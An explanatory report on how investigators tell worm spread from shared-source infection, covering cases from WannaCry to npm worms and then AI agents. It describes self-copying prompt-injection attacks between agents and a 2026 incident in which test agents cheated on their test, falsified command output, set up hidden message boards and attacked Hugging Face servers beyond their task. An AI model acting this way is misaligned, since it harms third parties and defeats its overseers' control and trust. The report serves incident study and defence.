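McNeil also had a recording of a compromised machine in Argentina attacking a honeypot through SMB. It included a lookup of a web domain that WannaCry checked before it ran, which tied the attack to WannaCry rather than to someone else using EternalBlue. A single attacking machine could have belonged to an outsider, but the program's code showed that infected machines were attacking others. ITWeb reports that each copy scanned 128 outside networks for targets.

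The evidence on how the worm first got into each organisation is weaker. ITWeb reasons that the first victim was probably a server that exposed SMB to the internet, since few organisations give their workstations publicly reachable addresses. In some organisations, the worm may have used a back door left by earlier intruders. McNeil also concluded that the attackers had searched for exposed SMB ports, but acknowledged that he had no logs or recordings from victims to prove it. He relied partly on reports that machines were already infected when employees arrived for work, which makes it less likely that somebody had just opened an attachment.

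### NotPetya: a poisoned update, then a worm inside each network

The NotPetya attack of 27 June 2017 looked like ransomware but gave its victims no way to recover their files. Ukrainian cyber police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone. Early accounts disagreed about how the program had got in. Deutsche Telekom listed three routes, including a "watering hole", a website that attackers infect because their intended victims visit it. CERT-EU (2017), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, was clear about how the program spread inside organisations, but said only that the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, was probably at least one way in.

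There were also reports of infection by e-mail. Cisco Talos thinks they most likely arose because some of the first infected machines also had Lokibot, an unrelated malicious program that had apparently arrived by e-mail. An investigator who examined one of those machines would have found a malicious e-mail and a destroyed disk, and could easily have assumed that the e-mail caused the damage.

Talos found that every installation had come through M.E.Doc's update system. The intruders had added a back door to three updates, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June, and it contacted the update server every two minutes to check for commands. On 27 June, an intruder with a stolen administrator's password changed the server's settings so that it passed these requests to a machine outside the company. The intruder could then send NotPetya to any organisation that had installed an update with the back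 door. Infections began that day, five days after the last of these updates, so an investigator who expected a shared source to produce victims right after an update's release would have looked at the wrong day.

The investigators separated the two stages with three kinds of evidence.

The first came from security software on the victims' machines, which recorded what M.E.Doc did. When M.E.Doc ran the first copy of NotPetya, its instructions exactly matched those the back door would have produced. On 18 May, ESET (2017), another security company, had seen a ransomware program called XData appear on machines immediately after M.E.Doc ran and then spread to others.

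The second was the update server's log. The redirected requests produced thousands of error messages, the first at 09:11:59 UTC and the last at 12:31:12. In Talos's data, no new organisation became infected outside those three hours and 19 minutes. A worm that spread between companies across the internet would have kept infecting new companies after the intruder restored the server's settings. The data covered only machines Talos could observe, so it may have missed a few later cases.

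The third was NotPetya's own code, which caused the infections inside each network. According to CERT-EU, it used EternalBlue and a second exploit, and also collected passwords from infected machines and used them with ordinary Windows administration tools. A machine with Microsoft's patch could therefore still be infected if a neighbouring one held a password for it.

NotPetya also reached organisations with no obvious connection to Ukraine. The Hill's *NotPetya installed on Ukrainian computers came with an email harvesting backdoor* describes the first victims as users of the accounting program M.E.Doc, from whom the malware passed to other computers on connected networks. A multinational company could therefore be infected through a single Ukrainian office that used the program.

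### BlueKeep: the worm that did not come

BlueKeep was a flaw in the service that lets people control a Windows computer remotely. Microsoft released a fix on 14 May 2019 and, unusually, included versions of Windows that it no longer supported. Microsoft's *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) called the flaw "wormable" because an attacker needed neither a password nor any action by the user, and warned of an outbreak like WannaCry.

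Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, had set up honeypots that offered only this service. They began crashing on 23 October, and eventually all but the one in Australia crashed. Beaumont noticed on 2 November. Hutchins at first suspected a worm, and iTnews' *Researchers spot BlueKeep worm hitting honeypots* reported one.

When Windows crashes, it saves part of its memory to a file. Beaumont shared one of these files with the security company Kryptos Logic, which analyzed it in *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019). The remote desktop driver had reserved more than 19,000 memory blocks of a type that normally numbers under 100, which suggested that an exploit had been filling memory with copies of its own data. The code in those blocks matched the BlueKeep module of Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing security. It downloaded a series of scripts from the attacker's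 server, and the last one installed a coin miner.

The crash file identified the exploit, but evidence of how the attack was spreading had to come from traffic. Kryptos Logic saw no jump in scanning of the remote desktop port like the one WannaCry had caused on the SMB port. After examining records of which machines contacted which, Hutchins wrote that the attack did not appear to be spreading by itself. He assumed a server was working through a list of vulnerable machines. Nexus Decode's *BlueKeep attacks are happening, but it's not a worm* (2019), which reproduces a ZDNet report, also quotes Jake Williams, a security specialist who saw only a small rise in traffic. Williams suggested that either there was no worm, or there was one that could not take off because too many machines had the patch or the exploit failed too often.

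The second possibility is worth calculating because the attacks crashed 10 of Beaumont's 11 honeypots. In the random-scanning model, a worm whose exploit works on one machine in eleven grows one eleventh as fast as one whose exploit always works. At that success rate, Code Red's population would have doubled about every five hours instead of every 26 minutes. A worm this slow could look like a small rise in traffic for days.

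Microsoft (2019) had evidence that pointed to human operators instead. Crashes of the remote desktop service rose from about 10 to 100 a day starting on 6 September, when Metasploit released the module. A September coin-mining campaign that did not use BlueKeep had contacted the same control server as the October attacks. The first attackers to use the flaw were most likely a group that already installed miners by other means and added a public exploit to its tools. They did not need to write a worm, although the flaw would have permitted one.

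### Log4Shell: an argument over the word "worm"

Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging component Log4j, was publicly disclosed on 10 December 2021 (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, *The Log4j Incident*, 2024). Log4j followed certain references in the text it recorded. An attacker could put such a reference in a web request, for example in the field that normally identifies the browser. When the server logged the request, it contacted a machine named in the reference and ran the code that came back. The exploit therefore usually needed a third machine besides the attacker's and the victim's.

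On 13 December, the researcher Greg Linares said he had seen evidence that somebody would develop a worm within 24 to 48 hours. SecurityWeek reported this alongside Hutchins's view that the fears were "overblown". The security professional magoo (2021), in *Forecasting log4j worms*, asked twelve colleagues how likely it was that evidence of a Log4Shell worm would appear within 90 days. Their combined answer was 65.58%. The definition of a worm was very broad, and included an old botnet that added the exploit or a program that depended on the attacker's servers. Nothing that met this definition appeared, and magoo gave the forecast an error of about 0.86. That figure matches the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" (0.656² + 0.656²). A forecast of 50% would have scored better, at 0.5.

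A researcher found a variant of Mirai that used both Log4Shell and an older flaw in Huawei routers, and some analysts wondered whether it was the first Log4Shell worm. FortiGuard Labs' *Mirai Malware that Allegedly Propagates Using Log4Shell Spotted in the Wild* agreed that the program could propagate but did not call it a worm, because an operator controlled its instructions and could start or stop them, and because it relied on an outside server to deliver the malware to each new victim.

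The second reason is much stronger, since a worm can also receive commands. Like the original Mirai, this variant could not infect anyone without an outside server. But a strict rule against outside dependence also produces odd results, as magoo points out. WannaCry looked up an outside domain before it ran, so it would count only as a "partial" worm, although it clearly spread from victim to victim. Reporting which outside machines a program needs, and for which step, is more informative than arguing over the label.

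The honeypot data did not look like a worm either. Shadowserver's *Log4j Scanning and CVE-2021-44228 Exploitation* (2021) counted 2,121 attacking addresses between 11 and 16 December, but only 419 in the last 24 hours. If the number of infected machines had doubled daily and they had all kept scanning, at least half of the addresses would have been active on the last day. Shadowserver was still extending its coverage at the start of the period, which would have made growth look faster than it was. AT&T Alien Labs also cited a count of ten different malicious programs using the flaw by 13 December, which suggests there were many attackers.

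### Shai-Hulud and the package worms

Developers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries. The main registry for JavaScript is npm. A package's maintainer publishes new versions with a token, a secret string that works like a password. Anyone who steals the token can publish a malicious version, and every developer who installs it is compromised from the same source.

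In September 2025 a malicious program called Shai-Hulud appeared in at least 187 npm packages, according to Krebs on Security (2025). A thief with many stolen tokens could have infected the same packages. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes the code that made it a worm. The program searched each victim's machine for an npm token, listed every package that the token could publish, added itself to them and published the results, so the next infections came from the victim's own account.

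Shai-Hulud needed a little more human help than Code Red because each infection required installing a package. But developers install packages routinely and build servers do so automatically, so nobody had to make an unusual mistake.

Shai-Hulud's code shows that it could spread, and other traces help to show where it had run. It put the credentials it stole into a new public GitHub repository (an online project folder) with "Shai-Hulud" in the name. Investigators could search for these repositories to get a list of victims that did not depend on the list of poisoned packages. To confirm that one victim infected another, they would have to show that a maintainer or build server had installed a poisoned package before the maintainer's own packages changed. Because anyone could have used the tokens in the public repositories, a later hijacking of a victim's account might be someone else's work.

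The number of packages is a poor measure of the number of victims, because one token may reach dozens of packages. IT-Online, citing an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, reports 190 packages and 530 poisoned versions, but the number of independent victims is the number of maintainers' accounts affected.

Another attack on npm happened at about the same time as the worm. Trend Micro describes hijacked packages that redirected cryptocurrency payments and presents the worm as one of the payloads in the same attack, while Kaspersky's *Massive npm infection* counts two major incidents within a month. It makes sense to count them separately because their purposes differed and only one of the programs copied itself.

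A second version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, took over 796 packages in November 2025, according to Datadog's *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). The 2026 cases are harder to classify.

- **SANDWORM_MODE (February).** The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) calls this an active worm campaign. The code could spread through stolen tokens after a delay of 48 to 96 hours, or at once on build servers. But the 19 known malicious packages were imitations with misspelled names, such as "suport-color", and Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that two accounts had published all of them. This proves that the program was able to spread, but the list contains no package that it had taken from a victim. Spread into private projects would not appear on such a list.
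- **Mini Shai-Hulud (May).** The attackers stole no token to get in. According to Akamai, they planted code in a store of reusable files belonging to TanStack, a popular set of packages. Eight hours later, TanStack's own release process ran that code, which took publishing rights from the build server's memory. From there it spread to packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and others. An investigator who looked for a stolen password at the start would have found none, although the later spread used the familiar method.
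- **ChainDrop (August).** Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports a new worm. The number of installs measures how widely people use the packages and is no evidence of how the malware moved between them.
- **The September releases.** Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that the security company Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four npm releases after a gap of 111 days. Repositories that appeared to hold the worm's source code had been on GitHub since 12 May, so, as with Mirai, anybody might have released it again.

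### The common errors

**Inferring a worm from a wormable flaw.** A flaw is "wormable" if an attacker could use it to build a worm. Whether anyone does depends on how reliable the exploit is and whether a worm suits the attacker's purpose, since a coin miner, for example, can earn money without copying itself.

**A further step in the same mistake is treating the ability to spread as proof of spread.** SANDWORM_MODE shows how easily people do this. If every known victim got the malware from the same one or two accounts or servers, its copying code may not have worked yet.

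Investigators can get the route of entry wrong if they infer it from the first machines they examine, which are not a random sample. Those machines belong to whoever called for help first, and they may carry older infections. Before naming a route, an investigator should check whether the suspected message or program is present on other victims. Malwarebytes changed its mind because it searched for the suspected e-mail and treated the failure to find it as evidence.

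NotPetya entered organisations through a poisoned update and then spread inside them as a worm, so no single cause explains all the cases.

A measuring tool can mislead after conditions change. When the BlueKeep attacks became known, Wanner (2019), in *Bluekeep exploitation causing Bluekeep vulnerability scan to fail*, checked a regular scan for vulnerable machines and found that almost all of them had disappeared. The scanning program gave up after 10 seconds, and the machines were answering too slowly, perhaps because miners were using their processors. With a limit of 30 seconds, they reappeared. At first it had looked as if an intruder had broken into nearly every machine and then repaired the flaw to keep others out.

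### Reporting the share of cases due to each route

When an outbreak spreads by several routes, a report should define a case, give the number of cases for each route, and include unexplained cases in the total. In an invented example, investigators examine 60 organisations chosen at random from those hit by an outbreak like NotPetya. Together, the organisations have 6,000 infected machines.

| Route | Organisations, by first entry | Machines, by immediate source |
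|---|---|---|
| Poisoned update | 45 (75%) | 120 (2%) |
| Link to an infected partner's network | 3 (5%) | 3 (less than 0.1%) |
| Spread inside the organisation | Does not apply | 5,400 (90%) |
| Unknown | 12 (20%) | 477 (8%) |

This is mainly a shared-source outbreak if you count organisations, but overwhelmingly a worm if you count machines. A headline that gives either description without saying what was counted will mislead.

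The update's share of this sample is between 75% and 95%, depending on how many of the 12 unexplained organisations received it. The share would be 45 out of 60 if none did and 57 out of 60 if all did. Leaving out the unexplained cases would give 45 out of 48, or 94%, but that is correct only if they resemble the others. This is doubtful because the malware destroys the disks that would have held the evidence.

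Investigators also need to estimate an upper limit for any route that nobody observed. In this example, none of the 48 explained organisations was infected by e-mail. If e-mail had caused 6% of explainable cases, a random sample of 48 would still include no e-mail infections about one time in twenty. The investigators can therefore say that e-mail probably caused fewer than 6% of explainable cases, but not that it caused none.

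To estimate what each defence would have achieved, investigators have to count each machine infected by internal spread under the route through which the malware first entered its organisation, not under its immediate source. The update was the immediate source for only 2% of the machines in the table, but the infections inside those 45 organisations all began with it, so blocking it in time would have protected most of the 6,000.

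## Spread and shared flaws among AI agents: the documented cases

NotPetya's investigators had to separate the effects of a poisoned update from those of a worm that spread inside each network. Investigators face a similar problem when many AI agents misbehave at once, because an agent may have picked up the fault from another agent or may share a weakness with it. Researchers have produced agent-to-agent spread in the laboratory, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 left enough records to check for both causes.

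### How agents come to fail alike

An agent feeds text to a language model, which chooses the agent's next action. The text includes the owner's instructions, the mail, files and web pages the agent opens, messages from other agents, and notes the agent saved earlier in its memory. The model receives all of this as one stream and cannot reliably tell the owner's instructions from those a stranger put in an e-mail. Attackers exploit this with *prompt injection*, text that gets a model to follow their instructions instead of the owner's. If the injected text also makes the agent pass the text on, it spreads like a worm.

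Such an infection can last if the agent has memory. An instruction normally disappears when the conversation ends, but if the agent saves it in its notes or settings, it comes back every time the agent starts.

Agents can also fail in the same way without contact with each other. Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead others. Unlike copies of the first Code Red, they do not behave identically, because their word choice is usually partly random. Agents may also share a flaw because they run the same program with the same default settings or install the same add-on.

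### Spread in the laboratory

Two early papers on self-replicating prompts appeared in 2024. Morris II, named after the 1988 Morris worm, used prompts that copied themselves between e-mail assistants. Prompt Infection described malicious prompts that copy themselves from one agent to the next within a group of cooperating agents.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested self-copying instructions on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that has more than 40,000 active installations. They ran several installations on one computer, cut off from the public internet, and let them communicate only through a simulated chat channel. They infected the first agent, which then tried to get a second agent to save the attacker's instructions in its own settings. They compared three routes: a link to a web page that held the instructions, an add-on from a public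 marketplace, and a direct message containing the full text.

A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the instructions, carried out a planted task after a restart, and included the instructions in its reply to a harmless message. The researchers ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of three routes, three planted tasks and five models, and 63% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. An infected agent could make up to three attempts in each trial. The average success rate across the five models was about 46% on the first attempt alone.

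The 63% is not a rate of spread, because a reply containing the instructions does not show that another agent followed them. To measure spread, the researchers started 90 chains of infection and followed each for up to five hops, where a hop is an infection passing from one agent to the next.

| Route | Successful trials (of 750) | Range across the five models | Average chain, in hops | Success per hop |
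|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 37% to 73% | 4.1 | 86% |
| Add-on | 82% | 53% to 91% | 4.8 | 96% |
| Direct message | 55% | 31% to 96% | 3.0 | 74% |

The chains are better evidence of a worm than the trials, because each victim infected the next. But the paper mentions no other model for this test, so it presumably used its default, Minimax-M2.5, which was the easiest of the five to infect. Other models would probably have produced shorter chains.

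Chains were shortest for direct messages because each agent had to write out the instructions again, and the wording gradually changed. An order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a colleague. An investigator who searched for exact copies of a text could therefore miss some victims.

Some infected agents also showed no damage. When Zhang and colleagues stopped agents from running unapproved commands, none of the planted tasks ran, but the agents still saved the planted instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%. Counting only the agents that did something harmful would have missed these carriers.

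The researchers also projected an outbreak across 40,000 installations, assuming that each infected agent is in contact with five others in every round. The easiest model to infect had an 84% infection rate, which gives about 4.2 new infections per agent. In the projection, nearly every installation is infected after seven or eight rounds. The infection rate was measured in a channel with no other traffic, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real channels would slow the spread, since people may notice a strange request and other messages compete for the agent's attention.

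Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested whether an infection could spread from one agent program to another. They used three open-source programs, which they do not name because the developers had not finished dealing with the weaknesses. In each program, a single message from an ordinary test account led to a chain of three infected agents. A fourth chain of the same length spread between programs. Nobody had to do anything after the first message, because the agents woke on a schedule, reread their saved task notes and posted to shared channels.

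The study shows that such chains are possible but not how often they succeed, because it does not give the number of attempts. It reports that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash followed the injected instructions 100% of the time, without giving the number of tests. Zha and Wang also warn that an infection could reach a whole group of connected agents within minutes, but they report no measured times.

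They also changed what the agents were allowed to do. Agents that could not send messages saved the instructions but did not pass them on, while agents that could not write files passed them on but did not save them. An investigator might therefore find the instructions in an agent's saved notes but not in its messages, or the reverse.

Both studies found evidence of spread from agent to agent in the laboratory. Neither recorded an infection outside the laboratory, and neither tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic offered at the time.

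### One item, many separate victims

The AgentWorm trials also show that a shared source can cause the same failure in many agents. The researchers reset the whole test environment before every trial, so no infection could pass between trials. In the 750 add-on trials, agents that had no contact with one another encountered nearly the same add-on, and 82% failed in the same way. The add-on was already installed before the trials, according to the paper's list of prepared parts, so this route may have been easier than it would be in practice.

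Failure rates depended on the combination of model and route. GLM-5, for example, failed in 90% of trials with the add-on but in only 39% with the direct message. If thousands of people ran agents on GLM-5 and installed the same bad add-on, most agents would probably fail within a short time, and the number of failures would look like an outbreak even if no agent had infected another.

Attacks through the web page or the add-on can also combine a shared source with a worm. An infected agent recommends the page or add-on to others, as a worm would, but each victim fetches it from the same place. As with Mirai, an investigator who saw only half of the evidence could be misled, since download records alone would suggest a shared source and chat logs alone would suggest a worm. Removing the page or add-on would stop new infections unless the attacker had another copy, whereas an infection by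 direct message carries everything it needs and doesn't depend on a shared source.

Shared settings can leave many agents open to the same infection. OpenClaw has a sandbox, a sealed-off area that discards an agent's changes to its own settings at the end of each session. No infection survived in any trial with the sandbox switched on. Zhang and colleagues also examined configuration files published on GitHub, and none of the 82 they could read had the sandbox switched on. Published files are not a random sample of all installations. Based on the 36 files that were backups of configurations people had actually used, the paper calculates that the true share with the sandbox on could be as high as 9.7%. Even so, it seems likely that most installations lacked this protection, just as most web servers lack a new patch in the first days after a flaw becomes public.

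This laboratory evidence and survey of settings show that one item could affect many agents separately, but not how many agents in everyday use have encountered such an item. The July incident is a real case of a shared flaw, which was in the tasks OpenAI gave its agents.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used. OpenAI did not pay for the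 work, but it chose the period under study and could remove non-public information. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's. The METR team had not seen that report, so OpenAI's statements below are the ones it made to the team.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of secret text, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July onward and intended them to work in isolation. But they all installed software from the same internal package store, and some discovered they could leave text there for others to read.

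Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board that grew out of this. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose filters against hacking requests had been switched off for the test.

The agents were originally looking for a way to pass the test without solving the task, and Hugging Face was not their first target. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by the Redwood member of the team, reports that within four hours the agents had found a general method for calculating the flags. But they reasoned that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. As far as METR could tell,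 OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their calculated flags.

Many agents then tried to find out how the scorer worked, and some looked for clues on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to get private files from the company's servers. By the afternoon another agent could run its own commands there. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

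### What the shared task and model explain

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the specified flaw cannot be used to get the flag. METR found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat through the package store were usually the ones with impossible tasks. The impossible tasks are a shared flaw in the ordinary sense, since one defect in the test affected many agents that had not yet been in contact with each other.

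The package store's records support this. Besides the 1.2 million entries that made up the board, there were about 18.8 million others, and more than 90% of a random sample of these were related to agents cheating on hacking tests. Much of the cheating therefore left traces outside the board, although some of those entries may have come from agents that also used the board.

The agents also invented message boards more than once. One was in use by 26 June. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the package store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages, so later agents could not have copied the idea from them. New agents were leaving messages for one another again by 17:00 UTC on 8 July, and about five hours later another agent, unaware of that exchange, took the first steps toward the main board. OpenAI's researchers told the METR team that these models had tended to build unauthorised message boards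 since at least May. The habit most likely came from the model, perhaps from its training, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how it arose.

A shared model may also explain why the agents understood one another so easily. The board's founder opened with a short, cryptic request for help, and other agents joined almost immediately. METR suggests that copies of the same model with similar tasks had enough in common to fill in what a message left out.

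The mistaken idea about the scorer is harder to classify. The agents had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, so each could have drawn the same wrong conclusion on its own. But the idea also spread through the board. When the founder handed its notes to another agent with the same task, it included a warning about the strict scorer. To separate the two causes, an investigator would have to check whether each agent mentioned the scorer in its reasoning before it first opened the board.

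### What the agents learned from one another

The attack itself spread mainly through the board. About 20% of the agents on the board were doing related work when one agent confirmed that private files could be obtained. After another agent repeated the method and posted it, the share rose to more than 90% within hours. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. A shared model and task cannot explain why so many agents changed course so soon after one message, because most of the agents had the same model and the same kind of task for days without attacking Hugging Face.

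The agents' reasoning helps to explain why they accepted the invitation. The METR team had AI agents sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour into groups that could overlap. The sorting agents marked 97 as looking for information about the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or for records of earlier attempts, and 25 as following another agent's assignment or a division of labor. The researchers did not check the sorting in detail, so these figures are rough.

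Other techniques can be traced more closely from one agent to the next. Some agents learned to falsify the recorded output of their own commands. At least three seem to have discovered how to do this independently, but their methods did not spread. On the afternoon of 9 July, another agent posted a method with reusable code. By the end of that day, at least 30 transcripts contained falsified output, and by 13 July at least 96 did, about 7% of the total. All the cases the researchers found were small tests.

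Private mailboxes on the board followed a similar path. One agent set up a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later a different agent introduced the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. Others began to use mailboxes, and one transcript shows an agent inspecting another's mailbox and deciding to copy the arrangement. The idea seems to have arisen separately at least twice, but it became common through copying.

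A few agents also directed others. The most active of them sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was running. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work from it, directly or through an intermediary.

The incident was still not a worm, because no program copied itself from agent to agent and the messages did not depend on hidden instructions to make their readers send them on. The agents read about a method and used it, although they often recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. The published evidence supports a mixture of shared flaws and spread, in which the faulty tasks and the shared model led many agents to look for ways to cheat, and one agent's discovery spread through the board and led to an attack by hundreds.

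### What the records leave out

METR's records of the board are unusually good. The team took 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had written them. This is close to an infection tree, though it covers messages and not every decision to join the attack. The team estimated the times of individual actions from clock readings in the transcripts. In a check, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but a few estimates were hours off, so the order of two events a minute apart is uncertain.

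The team also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught several of the agents' errors, expect that others remain, and cannot rule out that their account is misleading.

The decline of the attack is also hard to interpret. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators. The researchers do not know why, but they suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs. The drop in activity is therefore not evidence that the agents stopped attacking on their own or ran out of targets.

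The largest gap is the lack of a comparison group. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, although it had launched tens of thousands of agents. Many of the others must have had the same model and an impossible task but never found the board. Their transcripts would show how often such an agent turned to Hugging Face on its own. Without them, the evidence for the board's effect is the timing of the attack and what the agents wrote when they joined.

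## Applying the methods to a failure across many AI agents

A company that investigates its own agents can collect the comparison group that METR lacked, because it can examine agents that never used the suspect channel as well as those that did. If many copies of one agent start doing something their operator did not want, such as sending customer data to strangers, the operator can investigate in much the same order as the investigators of network outbreaks.

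| Step | Counterpart in a network outbreak | Suggests spread between agents | Suggests a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the suspect text or file on fresh agents | Running a captured worm in isolation | Agents given the item fail and pass it on | Agents fail just as often without it |
| Set out decoy mailboxes and documents | Network telescopes and honeypots | Failing agents send the item to a decoy | Agents fail, but nothing reaches the decoys |
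| Look for a recurring marker | Scanning signatures | An arbitrary detail turns up in one agent after another | Agents with no exposure produce the same detail |
| Compare first failures with first exposures | Infection timeline | Each agent fails after its own exposure | Agents fail after a model or prompt change |
| Trace messages back to the earliest case | Infection tree and patient zero | Chains that run through several agents | Short chains that all lead to one outside item |

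### Testing the suspect item

A fresh agent is a new copy with the same model, program and settings as the failing ones but an empty memory. The operator gives two groups of fresh agents the same task, includes the suspect text for only one group, and compares how often each group fails. The text should reach the fresh agents by the same route it reached the failing ones, because Zha and Wang found that agents obeyed planted text more often when their program loaded it as part of a user's message than when it loaded it as background configuration.

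One run of each proves little. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analyses a test in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 of the 2,376 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. If 20 fresh agents receive the item and none fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). It takes 59 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 5%.

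Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, ran a test of this kind with 20 scenarios, each with one forbidden action. Agents with an ordinary task took that action in 0 to 5% of scenarios, depending on the model. The researchers gave other agents the record of an agent that had already looked into the matter and was about to take the forbidden action, and told them only to continue. These agents took it in 40 to 95% of scenarios. When the researchers asked agents directly to take the action, the rates were 5 to 45 percentage points lower than when agents continued from the record.

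Each model went through each scenario only once, so a difference of five points reflects the result of a single scenario. The records also came from a model with weakened refusals, and the researchers placed them directly in the agent's history. Messages from other agents might be less persuasive. Still, the large gap between ordinary and exposed agents is good evidence that agents that rarely start something harmful may readily continue it.

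The researchers did not test whether the exposed agents passed the behaviour on. To find out, an operator has to show the first agent's output to a second, fresh agent and see whether it fails too. The operator also has to reset the whole environment between runs, because restarting an agent is not enough. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, in all 90 trials, the planted instructions were still in the agent's settings after five restarts.

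A low rate of adoption does not rule out a worm. If a failing agent reaches *d* others on average before it recovers or somebody stops it, and a share *q* of them adopt the behaviour, each failure leads to an average of *d* × *q* more. The outbreak can grow if this product is above 1. Text that only one agent in ten obeys can therefore spread if each agent that obeys it reaches more than ten others.

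The fresh agents must also be unable to reach one another. Wu and colleagues tested mini-SWE-agent, which runs each coding agent in its own container, a sealed-off environment on a shared computer. By default, two containers joined the same network, and the researchers could use one to read a file that the other was offering. Switching off the receiving container's network prevented this. An operator who believes its agents worked separately should check whether they could reach one another before ruling out spread.

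### Decoys and markers

Security teams have long planted fake passwords and files that nobody has a reason to use, so that any use reveals an intruder. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) traces this practice to honeypots. For agents, the decoy can be a mailbox or document that no task requires. A mailbox reveals more, because a message sent to it shows that an agent is passing something on and leaves a copy of the text. An opened document shows only that an agent strayed from its task, which may happen during an ordinary search. The operator should therefore set out decoys before an incident and count how often normally working agents touch them.

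*Optional Traps* (2026) tested decoys against attacking agents using ordinary fake assets and a fake credential. The paper avoided hidden instructions so that the decoys would not depend on how a particular model responds to prompts. It notes that few earlier studies had compared a system with decoys to an equally protected system without them, so there is little evidence of how much decoys add.

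Attacking agents can also recognise decoys and avoid them, according to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), which studies how to identify the model and software behind an attack. An agent that writes only to its owner's contacts will never reach a decoy mailbox that isn't one of them. An empty decoy mailbox is therefore weak evidence against spread, as is a quiet network telescope when a worm takes its targets from a list.

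The operator should next search messages, files and saved notes for a detail that recurs across the failing agents. In the July 2026 incident, for example, the agents began their board messages with "zz", which helped investigators pick out about 1.2 million entries from some 20 million. The best details to search for are arbitrary, such as a misspelt file name, because an ordinary phrase may recur by chance.

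### Comparing the times

For each agent, the operator needs the times of its first failure, its first exposure to the suspect item, and the last change to its model or prompt before it failed. The operator can then plot the failures by time since exposure and by time since the change. The real cause should usually produce the sharper peak. The delays between Witty's packets and the first appearance of new victims showed such a peak.

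Operators often release changes in stages, so failures from a faulty change rise as it reaches more agents, which can look like an infection spreading. During the release, the operator can test for this by comparing agents that have the change with agents that don't in the same hour. Launching more agents can also raise the total number of failures when nothing is spreading, so the operator should count failures per running agent. In the July 2026 incident, the number of agents on the message board grew partly because OpenAI had launched more of them.

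An agent may fail hours after exposure. It can save the text in its task notes and act on it only when it next runs and rereads them, much as CodeRedII lay dormant for a day. A test that counts only failures within a few minutes of exposure would miss these cases.

### Tracing back to the earliest case

The investigator has to find the text that made an agent fail, find out who wrote it, and repeat the search if the writer was another agent. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this search is difficult even within one agent. A user asks an agent to download a program from a web page and upload it to a code repository. An instruction planted on the page makes the agent add the attacker's login key to the account and later clear its own memory. Between those two actions the agent continues with the user's task, so legitimate and malicious steps alternate in the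 log.

Some tracing methods follow data from one step to the next, but they fail at steps such as clearing the memory, which takes no data from earlier steps. Others score each piece of text by how much it contributed to the harmful action, which may identify the web page but not the steps that followed. A third approach removes a piece of text and checks whether the action still happens, but legitimate steps can also influence the action and so look suspicious.

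*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a version of the third approach that suits agents whose behaviour varies between runs. The method reruns a step and measures how the range of outcomes changes. This helps separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) treats this distinction as central.

AgentTracer starts from the harmful action and works backwards, looking for steps that the user's request does not justify. It found where the planted text had entered in 94.17% of cases, with the attacks mixed among 9,000 ordinary tool calls. But the researchers built these attacks from existing test collections, so results in real incidents may be worse.

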